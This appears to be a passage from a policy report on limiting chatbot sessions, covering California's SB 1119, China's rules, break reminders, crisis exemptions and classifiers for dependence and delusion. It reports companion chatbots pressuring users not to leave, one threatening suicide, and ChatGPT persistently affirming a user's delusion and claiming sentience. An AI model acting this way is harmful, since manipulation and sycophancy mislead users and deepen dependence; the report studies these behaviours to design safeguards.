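A cap on messages fits the way a delusional spiral develops better than a time limit does. In Chandra and colleagues' model, the user's confidence changes with each reply, however long she takes to answer it. Messages are also easy to count, but they vary a lot in length. A pupil practising vocabulary may send forty one-word messages in ten minutes, while someone explaining a theory of the universe sends four very long ones, so a message cap would interrupt the pupil first.

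If the aim is to keep the context short, measuring its length directly works better than measuring time. Brooks's conversation averaged about 3,600 words an hour, so a two-hour session would have come to roughly 7,300 words, or 10,000 tokens. A model with a million-token context window can hold a hundred sessions of that size, so a time limit keeps the context short only if the product also clears the context when a session ends. However, users can't easily see how long the context is, so a limit based on its length may seem arbitrary to them.

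None of the limits in the table varies by time of day, even though the evidence on sleep gives a good reason to treat night-time use differently. An earlier version of SB 1119 banned push notifications between midnight and six in the morning and during school hours, but did not restrict chatting at those times. The final law turns off all push notifications by default. A night-time limit would protect sleep more directly than a limit on total daily use, but it would also shut people out when they are least likely to have anyone else to talk to.

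A product can combine measures. For example, it could cap daily active time and clear the context after a set number of messages or tokens. Bing's two caps worked somewhat like this, although both counted exchanges. The session cap kept each context short, and the daily cap limited total use.

### Where to set the threshold

No source bases its figure of one, two or three hours on measured harm. In 26 pages, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection describes deaths, lawsuits and research on sycophancy, but doesn't explain why the session limit should be one hour or the daily limit two. SB 243 doesn't explain its three hours, and neither the Chinese draft nor the final Measures explain their two. Microsoft came closest to giving reasons. It had seen the chatbot go wrong in sessions of fifteen or more questions, and said most people found their answers within five exchanges,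 but it did not measure harm to users.

Choosing a session limit requires deciding how much extra risk is acceptable, because the research doesn't establish a specific limit. Nobody in the trial by Fang and colleagues used ChatGPT enough for the trial to distinguish a one-hour limit from a three-hour one. *DelusionEval* found that the share of delusional replies rose by about four percentage points per 100 extra messages, so a designer willing to accept a rise of two points could clear the context after 50 messages. But that rate is an average for one model, so it doesn't identify a length at which replies suddenly become dangerous.

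Designers can at least be open about how they choose a limit. One method is to look at how people use the product and set the limit where few of them would notice it. Microsoft did something like this when it pointed out that only about 1% of conversations had more than 50 messages. The drawback is that the limit rises if everyone starts to use the product more.

Another way to choose a limit is to start from the user's free time. Suppose a schoolchild sleeps for nine hours, spends seven at school, and needs three for meals, washing and travel. Two hours of chatting would take up 40% of the remaining five. Whether that is too much is a value judgement, but parents can argue about it without knowing anything about language models.

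TechNet objected to putting any number into law, arguing that fixed limits replace the operator's own risk assessment, which SB 1119 elsewhere relies on to fit safeguards to each product. It also noted that California's definition of a companion chatbot includes general assistants, so the limits would apply to a 17-year-old using one for schoolwork. This is a good example, because an hour may not be enough to work through an essay or a set of physics problems. The point about risk assessment is less convincing, because an operator would be judging how much to restrict the use of its own product. Parents can check a one-hour limit with a clock, but they have no way to check a risk assessment.

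The right threshold also depends on what happens when the user reaches it. A break reminder is a minor interruption and can come early, but a hard stop needs a higher threshold or an easy way to get an exemption.

### When a session ends

What counts as one session depends on the idle gap, the period of inactivity after which the product restarts its count. SB 1119 limits a "single continuous usage session" without defining one, and the Chinese Measures don't define continuous use. Fan Kefeng, deputy director of the China Electronics Standardization Institute, has said that supporting standards still need to be developed, according to Economic Information Daily's *New Regulations on the Administration of Anthropomorphic AI Interaction Services Take Effect* (2026). Such a standard could define continuous use, but for now companies have to choose the gap themselves.

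A session limit does very little if a short gap is enough to end a session. Someone who chats for four 55-minute sessions, with five-minute breaks between them, will have chatted for three hours and 40 minutes in just under four hours. If each break ends the session, they never reach a one-hour limit or see a two-hour or three-hour reminder.

The table shows how much a person could chat in a 16-hour waking day under a one-hour session limit with no daily cap, if they always stopped at 55 minutes and waited just long enough for the count to reset.

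| Idle gap that resets the count | Most chatting in a 16-hour day |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 14 hours 40 minutes |
| 15 minutes | 12 hours 45 minutes |
| 30 minutes | 10 hours 30 minutes |
| 60 minutes | 8 hours |

With a five-minute gap, Brooks could have chatted for as long as he did without ever reaching the limit.

A longer gap causes a different problem if the product counts clock time. With a 60-minute gap, a person who asks a quick question every 40 minutes would be in one session all day, even if they used the chatbot for only half an hour in total. Counting active time avoids this, so it works well with a long gap.

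A product could also let the count fall gradually during a break, for example by one minute for every two minutes away. After 55 minutes of chatting and a five-minute break, the count would stand at 52.5 minutes, and the user would reach the one-hour limit after another 7.5 minutes of chatting. Over a 16-hour day, this would allow at most six hours of chatting, which is much less than 14 hours and 40 minutes but still a lot. The rule would also be harder to explain to a child than "one hour".

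A daily cap solves most of this, so SB 1119's two-hour daily total matters more than its one-hour session limit. A child who tried the four 55-minute sessions would have to stop ten minutes into the third. But the law doesn't specify when a day begins. If the count resets at midnight, a child could chat for two hours before midnight and two more after it, interrupted only by the session limit. Applying the cap to any 24-hour period would prevent this.

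Social media apps can track both daily totals and continuous sessions. Instagram, for example, has a daily time limit that adds up the day's use and a break reminder that counts uninterrupted time.

### Several devices and several apps

A timer stored on a phone doesn't carry over when the user switches to a laptop, so the operator has to store the count on its own servers and link it to the account. Users would still get a new count if they opened a second account or chatted without logging in.

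An earlier version of SB 1119 limited a "single conversation" to one hour, so a child could have got around the limit by starting a new chat. The final version limits continuous use of "a companion chatbot" to one hour, and total daily use of all the companion chatbots one operator controls to two hours. This may still leave a smaller loophole. If each character on a platform counts as a separate chatbot, a child could switch to another character after an hour, although the time spent with both would count towards the daily limit.

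Time on a second operator's app counts toward a separate total. A child with three apps could chat for two hours on each, six hours in all, without breaking any of the limits. Only a system that covers all the apps, such as the phone's operating system, could add these hours together. California is already setting up part of such a system, and from 2027 parents will be able to set a device to send apps a signal with the user's age bracket. The signal won't include minutes of use, and adding them would create a record of how much each person talks to chatbots.

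Another reason to be careful about a shared cap for adults is that a hard stop across every chatbot might have locked Brooks out of Gemini. He began to recover when he put his theory to Gemini and got an honest answer.

### Who can change it

A limit that users can switch off serves people who already want to cut down. YouTube's *Take a break reminder* is on by default for users aged 13 to 17 and off for adults, but users of any age can change the setting at any time. Anthropic has tested a gentler tool for its chatbot Claude. 9to5Mac's *Claude AI may ask you if you’re using it too much* describes a beta feature that helps people reflect on their past use and may prompt them to use Claude less. Neither tool forces users to stop. The next section covers how well reminders and caps change behaviour.

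Under SB 1119, a parent can raise or remove the time limits, and can block an under-16 from the chatbot entirely. If no parent has linked an account, the defaults stay in place. This protects a child whose parents have never heard of the setting, but a 17-year-old with an absent or hostile parent has no way to get a third hour, even for homework. The law doesn't specify how an operator should verify that a linked account belongs to a parent, so some children will probably set up a parent account themselves.

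China's rules require providers to offer a minors' mode whose options include time limits, but they don't set a number of hours.

The case for letting users decide is stronger for adults, and a hard stop they can't change is difficult to justify when most heavy users come to no harm. A product could let adults set their own limit and tighten it immediately, but make them wait a day before loosening it. Someone who set a limit at breakfast couldn't remove it at two in the morning in the middle of an exciting conversation. This would not help people who never see a reason to set a limit, and Brooks would probably have been one of them.

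A company can always change its own limits, as Microsoft did within days. It can also sell the right to exceed them, as OpenAI did with the usage limit that Brooks hit. A safety limit has to be separate from this kind of commercial limit, or the heaviest users can pay to exceed it.

### What is cleared at the end

When a session ends, the product may keep the model's context, any persistent memory drawn from it, and a transcript that the user can reopen. If the product clears the context but keeps the memory, the next session can begin with the same theory, pet name and declared bond. The chatbot's earlier replies can then still influence its later ones through the memory, even though the timer has reset.

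Bing cleared the context after every session and at first limited sessions to five exchanges. SB 1119 requires persistent memory to be off by default, but operators may turn it on by default for 16- and 17-year-olds if they have effective controls to stop it weakening the safety measures. One example the law gives of such a control is a limit on the number of turns in a conversation.

These older teenagers may also reopen and continue a stored conversation, provided the operator doesn't use it to build a lasting profile of them. That exception weakens the session limit considerably. Even with persistent memory switched off, a 16-year-old who reaches one hour can return later and continue the same chat with all the earlier text back in the model's context. The exception doesn't mention younger children, so reopening an old chat presumably counts as persistent memory for them and is off by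 default. For the older group, an operator could keep old conversations readable but require users to start a new one to send more messages.

Deleting all chats would be a mistake. An earlier version of SB 1119 would have put children's chats in an "ephemeral mode" by default, permanently deleting them from the operator's systems within 48 hours. This would have protected children's privacy but destroyed the evidence when something went wrong. Hill and Freedman could reconstruct the Brooks case, and Adler could analyse it, only because Brooks could export his history. The final law drops the 48-hour deletion and requires the operator to keep the record for at least three years where a child is at risk of serious self-harm.

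Some information may be worth keeping for the next session, since the models that grew more protective with "Lee" drew on the earlier conversation. SB 1119 allows this by excluding information necessary for a child's safety from its definition of persistent memory. A product could therefore discard a child's theory about the universe but keep a note that the child mentioned suicide the day before.

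### Brooks under a two-hour cap

A cap of two hours a day would have limited Brooks to 42 hours over 21 days, 14% of the reported 300. If he chatted without a break on the first day, the cap would have stopped him about six hours before he asked ChatGPT whether he sounded delusional. It would also have left him 22 hours a day for everything else, instead of ten. But at his usual pace, 42 hours would still have produced more than 150,000 words, so a false belief would have had ample opportunity to grow.

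No such cap covers adults. In California, a company that prefers not to check ages can apply the children's defaults to everyone, so some adults may meet the two-hour limit after July 2027. The company can lift the limit once it knows a user is an adult. China's reminder does apply to adults. If Brooks had used a chatbot under that rule without long pauses, he would have received up to 150 reminders to keep track of the time. His first conversation might not have qualified for any, because he began by asking about pi, and the Measures exclude question-and-answer services that don't involve continuing emotional interaction.

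## Enforcing the limit and ending the conversation

Brooks could have dismissed all 150 reminders and carried on. A limit's effect depends on how hard it is to ignore. There are two options between a break reminder and a hard stop. A product can add friction, which makes continuing slower or harder, for example with a 30-second wait before each reply. Or it can set a default limit, which stops the conversation unless the user or a parent has lifted it in the settings.

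One limit can work differently for different people. SB 1119's session limit is a default that the parent can change, but a hard stop for the child. A product can also tighten enforcement in stages, with a reminder after 90 minutes, slower replies after two hours and a lock after three.

### ChatGPT's break reminder

The best-known chatbot reminder is one of the gentler measures. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) announced it on 4 August 2025. During a long session, a pop-up tells users that they have been chatting a while and asks whether this is a good time for a break. Neither of its two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful", is labelled as a way to stop. The announcement doesn't state how long a session must last before the pop-up appears, or whether it led anyone to take a break in testing. OpenAI said it would keep adjusting when and how the reminder appears,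 so users may have seen other versions since then.

A chatbot can also add friction, which makes a conversation harder to continue without ending it. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, tried six kinds of friction on 24 people doing short writing tasks. One hid each reply behind a cover that users had to slide away again every 15 seconds. Another rejected any message shorter than 20 words. All six made the tasks slower and more demanding, but people felt that the finished text was more their own.

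Chen and Gero wanted people to think harder while using a chatbot, not to use it less, so their results don't show whether friction shortens a session. They considered adding a long wait before each reply but dropped the idea because it seemed out of proportion to a short exchange and might feel like a punishment. Some kinds of friction could even backfire with a user like Brooks. Making him write more and feel more ownership of the result would probably not have weakened his belief in Chronoarithmics.

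### Do reminders and caps change behaviour?

Nobody appears to have published a trial of break reminders or time caps for chatbot users. In the closest experiment, *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day to give up AI assistants entirely, about half of them for fourteen days and the rest, a control group, for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI services and checked each person's ChatGPT account for messages sent from other devices.

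Loneliness fell more in the fourteen-day group, by about a tenth of a standard deviation, a small effect. The group also reported more in-person contact and more social support. Some people had asked relatives for recipes or colleagues for ideas instead of asking ChatGPT. Two weeks after the block ended, the fourteen-day group was still less lonely than the control group. The trial found no significant effect on mood or general wellbeing.

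This is mildly encouraging for session limits, but everyone in the trial had agreed to give up AI for $40 a week, and almost a fifth of those who finished the fourteen days still used an assistant during that time. Dropout was also uneven, with 26% of the control group and 14% of the fourteen-day group missing the final survey, although an analysis that adjusted for this gave similar results. The benefit was larger for people who had had an account for longer, but it didn't depend on how many minutes a day they had been using ChatGPT. If long hours were the main problem, the heaviest users should have gained the most.

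The best evidence on reminders comes from social media and gambling, and it is discouraging. In March 2023, TikTok introduced a 60-minute daily limit for minors, which they could easily bypass or switch off. According to a lawsuit by the state of Kentucky, described in ABC News' *TikTok was aware of risks kids and teens face on its platform*, the prompts cut teenagers' average use from 108.5 minutes a day to 107 in the company's own experiment. The same 1.4% reduction would take about twelve minutes off Brooks's fourteen hours.

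The complaint also alleges that TikTok judged the feature partly by whether it improved public trust through media coverage, and planned to "revisit the design" if it reduced teenagers' use by more than 10%. TikTok replied that the complaint cherry-picks quotes and takes outdated documents out of context. If the allegation is right, the 1.4% figure came from a prompt that the company didn't want to work too well, and a better prompt might do more.

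Auer, Malischnig and Griffiths (2014), in *Is "Pop-up" Messaging in Online Slot Machine Gambling Effective as a Harm Minimization Strategy?*, studied a message that appeared after 1,000 consecutive games, comparing 400,000 gambling sessions from before its introduction with 400,000 from after. Nine times as many people stopped at that point after the message was introduced, but they were only about 1% of those who saw it. In *Deposit Limit Prompt in Online Gambling for Reducing Gambling Intensity*, a randomised trial with 4,328 Finnish customers of a gambling site, Ivanova, Magnusson and Carlbring (2019) prompted some customers to set a deposit limit. Over 90 days, these customers lost as much money as those who received no prompt.

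Gamblers, unlike chatbot users, have money at stake, and someone 1,000 games into a session may be unusually hard to stop. But a chatbot reminder after two or three hours would also reach mainly people who are absorbed in what they are doing. A break reminder probably helps those who were nearly ready to stop. It is easy enough to add that it is worth having, but a regulator who requires nothing else should expect little effect.

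### China's gaming limits

A hard stop should have more effect than a reminder, and the largest test of one comes from video games. From November 2019, game companies in China had to limit players under 18 to 90 minutes a day, or three hours on public holidays, and block them from playing between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m.

*No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming* (Zendle, Flick and colleagues, Nature Human Behaviour, 2023) analysed seven billion hours of play from the eleven weeks before China's rule and the eleven weeks after it. Heavy play, defined as more than four hours a day on six days of the week, rose slightly, from 0.77% of player profiles in an average week to 0.88%. It rose by more in several countries without such a rule, including Belgium and Sweden, so the rule probably didn't cause the increase. The researchers also followed 10,000 regular players individually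 and found no fall. They found no fall in September 2021 either, when China cut the allowance to one hour on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays.

The data contain no ages, so they can't distinguish an ineffective policy from one that worked on children while adults played as before, although people often cite this result as proof that time limits fail. The gaming company Tencent reported that minors accounted for only 6.4% of the playing time on its games in September 2020, though their share may have been larger before the rule. If minors also made up 6.4% of heavy players and the rule had stopped all of them, the share of heavy players would have fallen from 0.77% to 0.72%, and ordinary week-to-week changes would have hidden the difference. Zendle and colleagues still consider an ineffective policy the most plausible explanation.

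A chatbot designer can learn more from how children could get round the rule than from the headline result. Children could borrow an adult's account or switch to games whose makers ignored the rule. The data came from games built with Unity, a common development tool that small studios use, and many of these studios may have had no way to check ages. Most people use chatbots from a few large companies, which a regulator can monitor more easily than thousands of game studios. But children could use a borrowed account to get round a chatbot's limit just as easily as a game's.

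### What the chatbot replies to a goodbye

A reminder may prompt the user to type "I should go", but the chatbot's reply can then persuade the user to stay.

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) reports how six companion apps responded to a goodbye. In 200 conversations per app, a language model posing as a user exchanged four messages with a companion and then said it was leaving. Across five of the apps, 37% of the replies used emotional pressure to keep the user there. The rate was 59% on PolyBuzz, 57% on Talkie, 31% on Replika, 26.5% on Character.AI and 13.5% on Chai. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, produced no such replies.

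The researchers tested whether such replies work by asking 1,161 American adults to chat for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and then say goodbye. Jessie gave one of six replies, and people could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a similar goodbye with one of the replies and rated from 0 to 100 how inclined they would be to give up the app.

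| Reply to the goodbye | Average time stayed | Average messages sent | Inclination to give up the app |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A plain farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 | 46 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 0.98 | 48 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 | 70 |
| "I didn't even get an answer!" | 55 seconds | 1.46 | 60 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.60 | 43 |
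| Grabs the user's arm: "No, you're not going" | 63 seconds | 1.59 | 74 |

Every manipulative reply kept people in the conversation longer than the plain farewell did, and enjoyment didn't explain any of the extra time. When the chatbot promised one more thing, people stayed out of curiosity, while some of the other replies made them angry enough to answer back. The researchers also read 250 of the conversations in which people kept writing. Three-quarters of these people repeated that they wanted to leave, and 43% answered politely, as they might to a person.

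The curiosity hook was the most effective reply, and people who got it were no more inclined to give up the app than those who got a plain farewell. Customer dislike might therefore lead a company to drop the clingy replies but not the hook. In another experiment, the hook worked as well after five minutes of conversation as after 15.

The hook held people for an extra 82 seconds on average, which is trivial compared with a two-hour session. However, these were paid participants who had just met Jessie, and a companion can use the hook at every goodbye. A companion may also be able to keep people longer when they are more attached to it. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) draws on interviews with 16 young adults who were or had been in romantic relationships with AI companions. It describes companions that coaxed users into further conversation and begged for love, and one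 that threatened suicide when the user suggested breaking up. Interviews with 16 people recruited largely through online communities can't show how common this is.

Nobody at the companies need have written these lines, since a model that has learned from fiction and romance could produce them by itself. But Character.AI displayed a fixed pop-up to people trying to delete their accounts, which warned them that they would lose "the love we shared", according to UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?*

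Under SB 1119, companion chatbots may not discourage children from taking breaks. A plea not to leave clearly breaches this rule. "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" is harder to judge because it contains no argument against leaving, yet it is the reply that kept people longest. A regulator could resolve this by counting any new enticement to stay after a goodbye as discouragement.

A more reliable remedy is for the product, not the model, to respond when a user says goodbye or reaches a limit. The product could show a short fixed farewell and give the model no further turn. Recognising a goodbye is fairly easy. De Freitas and colleagues used a list of 60 expressions, such as "gtg" and "ttyl", and a manual check confirmed that it was accurate. An inspector could repeat their test on any app, because it needs only an account and some goodbye messages to send.

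### When the product ends the conversation

Some assistants can end a conversation themselves. In August 2025, Anthropic gave two of its Claude models this ability, mainly as a precaution in case the models' own welfare matters. A model can use it as a last resort when a user persists with abusive or harmful requests, or when the user asks it to end the conversation. The user then can't send more messages in that conversation but can open a new one immediately.

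This feature would do little for someone in a delusional spiral, because the model decides when to use it, and a model that has spent two weeks praising a theory is unlikely to end the conversation. Brooks was also friendly, so a rule about abuse would not have applied. However, Anthropic told the models not to end a conversation when the user might be at risk of harming themselves or someone else, and that rule is worth copying.

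Losing a companion chatbot can hurt users, as the closure of Soulmate showed, and so can changes to one. De Freitas and colleagues note that users reported reactions resembling grief when Replika removed erotic role-play from its app. In posts analysed in *Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026), users describe feeling "pushed away" from a virtual companion after updates.

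These losses were permanent and often came without much warning. A session limit is temporary and the user knows when it will end, so it should cause less distress, although nobody seems to have measured this. Clearing the chatbot's context is the greater risk. Teenagers in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026) described having to remember experiences they cared about because their companion kept losing them. A product that clears the context every night to weaken a delusion also clears it for every attached user, and some may experience each reset as a small version of the Replika change.

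A product can make the ending easier to bear by warning the user ten minutes ahead, letting them finish the current exchange, showing when the chat will reopen and keeping the old conversation readable. It should also explain that a time limit closed the chat, so that users don't think the companion chose to end it.

### A crisis at minute 59

Suppose a 16-year-old has a one-hour session limit. After 59 minutes with a companion chatbot, she writes that she wants to kill herself.

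A timer that only counts minutes would lock the chat sixty seconds later and show a notice that her time is up, even though she has just disclosed the worst thing on her mind. The chatbot may have just asked whether she is safe, and she couldn't answer. If it had given her a crisis line number, the lock might cover it.

Switching the timer off and letting the same conversation run on would be a mistake too, because the model may become less likely to discourage self-harm as the history grows, as GPT-5.4 did in *DelusionEval*. The exemption should keep the girl in contact with someone without prolonging the conversation she was having. It could work like this:

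1. A sign of crisis pauses the timer. The threshold for this can be low, because a mistaken pause costs only a few minutes of extra chat.
2. The product stops any role-play or story and opens a fresh context. It passes on a short note of what she has written about the danger and limits the model to her safety and finding help.
3. It offers her a person straight away. This could be a crisis line that she can call or text with one tap, or someone she chose when she set up the account. *Recommendations for Mental Health Chatbot Conversations*, a review of research on mental health chatbots, includes both helpline numbers and a named trusted contact among its recommendations.
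4. The chat stays open until a person has answered. If the line is busy, the product offers another.
5. Once she is talking to someone, or is safe and wants to stop, the session ends. The number stays on the screen, and the extra minutes don't count towards her daily total.

If she refuses to talk to anyone, the restricted chat should stay open, because locking it would punish her for being honest. A teenager who typed a suicidal sentence just to get more time would get only a conversation about safety and crisis lines, with no way back to the companion.

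A company can display a public crisis line at almost no cost, but it doesn't control how quickly anyone answers, which is the weak point of relying on one. An operator that locks children out by design could reasonably be required to pay for staff who can take over when a child is locked out during a crisis.

### Objections to stopping people

Adults can object to hard stops because they should be free to decide how to spend their evenings. The same objection applies to manipulative farewells, since most of the people who stayed to argue with Jessie had already decided to leave.

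Limits may also take support away from people who have no other. The experiment by Zhao and colleagues is somewhat reassuring, because average loneliness fell when people lost their assistants. But 84% of its participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity, so it is weak evidence about people whose only confidant is a companion chatbot. Even in this group, 9% of those who described how their social lives had changed during the fourteen days reported worse or mixed results. For isolated adults, reducing use gradually and helping them find company would be safer than a sudden lock.

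People may also move to another app. In a study described in the American Psychiatric Association's *Take a Break from Social Media and AI Chatbots*, young adults who chose to take a week's break from social media cut their use of it by almost 90 minutes, but their total screen time stayed about the same. Their anxiety and depression still eased, so switching isn't always a failure. For chatbot users, the result depends on which app they switch to. Someone locked out of a general assistant might open an app like PolyBuzz, which responded to more than half of goodbyes with emotional pressure. This is an argument for applying limits to every operator and enforcing them on small ones first, since they are the most likely to ignore the rule.

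Long sessions are often harmless. A programmer may work with an assistant all day, and a limit designed for companionship would interrupt that work for no benefit. Chen and Gero found that the same friction could help or obstruct people, depending on what they were trying to do. Developers could limit only personal conversation and role-play, but Brooks's sessions looked like work because he was discussing mathematics and having the chatbot write code. An exemption for work would therefore have to end when other signs of trouble appear.

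The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, opposes all statutory time limits for chatbots. In *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, Ambrose (2026) argues that legislators are reusing social media policies that never worked, for a very different technology. Ambrose also warns that the nearly 100 state bills on chatbots could create a patchwork of rules that would be hard to comply with and do little for children. Ambrose instead favors parental controls, including time limits that parents set.

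TikTok's 1.4% supports Ambrose's view of weak limits. But some chatbots give worse replies as a conversation grows, which is a reason for session limits that social media never had. Ambrose and SB 1119 are also closer than they look, since both let parents choose the hours. The difference is that under Ambrose's approach, a child whose parents never open the settings would have no limit.

Legislators often combine break reminders with notices that the chatbot isn't human, as California did in SB 243, but the dispute over these notices is separate. Supporters expect people to become less attached if they are repeatedly reminded that the chatbot can't feel. Linnea Laestadius and Celeste Campos-Castillo, the researchers behind the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee summary cited earlier, reply that people in relationships with chatbots already know this and become attached anyway. Many confide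 in a chatbot because it isn't human and won't judge them or gossip, and confiding makes people feel closer, so the notices might increase attachment.

Laestadius and Campos-Castillo's more serious concern is that a lonely person could feel lonelier when told repeatedly that their one source of comfort isn't a person. In the most extreme case, someone might want to leave this reality to join the chatbot, a wish that appeared in the last message of a young person who died by suicide. These concerns come from an opinion paper, and no published experiment seems to have tested whether the notices help or harm. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo want to find out when to send the notices and when to hold them back, not to abolish them. Until someone does that research, a product can at least suggest sleep without mentioning what the chatbot is, and it shouldn't interrupt a user who has just written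 about being alone to say that the chatbot isn't a person.

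## Detecting dependence and false beliefs

To slow down someone like Brooks but leave a programmer alone, a product has to tell the two apart using only what they type, what the chatbot answers, and when each message is sent. An escalation trigger turns these records into a decision in five steps: choose what to detect, pick signals, label the messages, add up the labels over several days, and compare the total with a threshold.

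### From messages to a trigger

The first step in detecting dependence is to define it, and definitions differ a lot. OpenAI looks for signs of "exclusive attachment to the model" at the expense of relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks, describes emotional dependence as intense need and craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission, and habits of mind such as self-deception. Someone who craves a nightly chat but still sees friends and goes to work might fit the second description but not the first.

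*From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts reliance as overreliance when it becomes compulsive or exclusive, or when it reduces the user's autonomy. This avoids having to decide how much emotional support from a chatbot is too much. Any harm is recorded separately. To detect false beliefs, Mehta and colleagues look for apparent belief in something impossible or highly implausible, and exclude jokes, stories and hypotheticals.

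The second step is to choose signals. Usage logs already contain the hours per day and the share at night. Other signals have to come from the text of the conversation. Users may write that only the chatbot understands them, that they have stopped seeing friends, or that they have a special destiny, and either the user or the chatbot may declare love.

Next, a classifier labels each message. Many classifiers are language models that receive the message, a few earlier ones and a description of one sign, and output whether that sign is present. Smaller programs need less computing power. *AI Psychosis* trained one on 3,000 Reddit posts, half of them from forums where people discuss delusions. It gives every message a score that a product could follow over time. Of the posts it flagged in a set it had not seen, 94% came from the delusion forums. But when two people labelled 100 posts by hand,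 their labels matched the forum for only 80, so the score partly measures whether a message resembles posts on those forums.

The fourth step is to add up the labels, and a careless method can make nearly every long conversation look dangerous. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags 1% of ordinary messages, and the product flags any conversation with at least one flagged message. If the errors are independent, a 14-message conversation has a 13% chance of a false flag, and a 300-message conversation has a 95% chance. Judging conversations by the share of messages flagged avoids this problem.

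The window should also cover more than one bad evening, since no single session would show a change in where someone prefers to seek support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that regulators should look at how a person's habits of seeking support change over time, because a month of routine chatbot use can shift their preference from people towards AI.

The last step compares the level and the trend with separate thresholds. For example, a product might trigger a response when at least 10% of a user's messages over seven days carry a label, or when the share is at least three times that user's average over the previous four weeks. A user who has been at 12% for a year would set off only the first rule, while the second would catch someone who goes from 1% to 6% in a week, possibly early enough for a mild response to help. The trend rule needs a minimum number of messages,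 or a rise from one labelled message to three would trigger it. It also can't work for new users, who have no earlier weeks to compare.

### The chat logs of 19 users

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* shows what these signs look like in severe cases, using logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm. The researchers defined 28 labels after reading the logs, then used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to apply them to 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations. The model scored how well each message fit a label on a scale from 0 to 10, with the three previous messages as context. Most labels required a score of at least seven, but those about self-harm and violence required at least nine.

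Praise and encouragement were the most common sign, appearing in 65% of the chatbots' messages. All 19 users repeatedly treated the chatbot as a person and expressed friendship towards it, and 15 sent at least five messages expressing romantic interest. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to do the same within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient.

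Conversations tended to be longer when either the user or the chatbot sent romantic messages, or when the chatbot claimed to be sentient, overstated its abilities or told the user that their ideas had grand significance. A product could therefore watch for these messages before a session becomes long.

To check the automatic labels, human raters read ten messages the model had flagged for each label and another ten per label chosen at random, 560 in all. The model's labels matched the majority view of three raters on 77.9% of them. The model missed eight of the 191 messages that the raters thought deserved a label, but the raters rejected 116 of its 299 flags. Among the randomly chosen messages, which are closer to what a product would process, they rejected 30 of 49 flags.

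Accuracy varied greatly between labels. Each percentage below is a share of either the user's or the chatbot's messages, averaged across the 19 users.

| Label | Share of messages | Flags that human raters confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chatbot claims or implies sentience | 21.2% | 13 of 14 |
| Chatbot expresses romantic interest | 9.1% | 11 of 12 |
| User expresses isolation | 1.6% | 9 of 10 |
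| User expresses romantic interest | 5.8% | 9 of 12 |
| User endorses a delusion | 15.5% | 8 of 12 |
| Chatbot misrepresents its abilities | 36.7% | 5 of 14 |
| Chatbot ascribes grand significance | 37.5% | 4 of 13 |

These are small samples, but the last row suggests that talk of a special destiny, which was very prominent in Brooks's case, is hard to detect. The human raters also often disagreed with each other about this label, so the 37.5% is probably too high. Declarations of love and claims of sentience look like much better signals because they are usually explicit.

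Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts, and confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal and 82 of the 133 flagged as violent. Some errors in other categories came from misreading the context. For example, the model labelled a chatbot's plea to put down a knife as discouraging violence against others, when the user seemed to be in danger of self-harm.

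The researchers don't claim that their labels can separate delusional conversations from ordinary ones. They had no comparison group, and many of the labels also fit harmless chats. They recommend the tool for broad statistics or for selecting messages for a person to read. They also doubt that current automated interventions work, partly because many participants went through repeated crises while talking to chatbots.

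### Monitoring the chatbot's replies

A company can monitor its chatbot's messages as well as the user's. Adler tested ChatGPT's messages in the Brooks transcript with classifiers that OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had released months earlier. According to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals*, more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages in a 200-message sample showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed that he was unique.

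*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes how the original 25 classifiers worked. Five of them first screened a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, low self-esteem, problematic use and possible dependence. If one of these flagged the conversation, the system ran the related classifiers from the other 20, which looked for more specific signs, such as a user seeking support or a chatbot using a pet name. This saved a lot of computing, because most conversations had little emotional content. The team ran the classifiers on more than three million conversations without anyone reading them.

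But Phang and colleagues checked each classifier against only a small set of examples, and intended the classifiers to describe general patterns, not to judge individual conversations precisely. Adler's percentages also lack a comparison with ordinary conversations. If ChatGPT agreed just as steadily with people planning a holiday as it did with Brooks, the 85% figure would do little to distinguish his conversations from ordinary ones. A threshold has to be based on the difference between harmful and ordinary conversations.

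Akpinar, Kim and colleagues at Microsoft (2026) come closer to that comparison in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*. They built a detector for eight kinds of chatbot behaviour, including claims to have feelings or a body, pleas for the user to stay, and promises of unconditional agreement. A statistical classifier that takes little compute screens each reply, and a language model then judges only the suspicious ones. On a test set labelled by a person, 86% of the flags were right and the detector found 76% of the cases, averaged over the eight behaviours.

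The detector flagged 14.9% of chatbot replies in the *DelusionEval* conversations, which came from people who had experienced delusions, but only 1.5% in WildChat, a large collection of general chats. WildChat used older models, which may explain part of the gap. After flagging a behaviour, the detector was between 3.6 and 7.3 times as likely as usual to flag the same behaviour in the next reply. This supports looking for runs of flags, although ten flags in a row are weaker evidence than ten on separate days.

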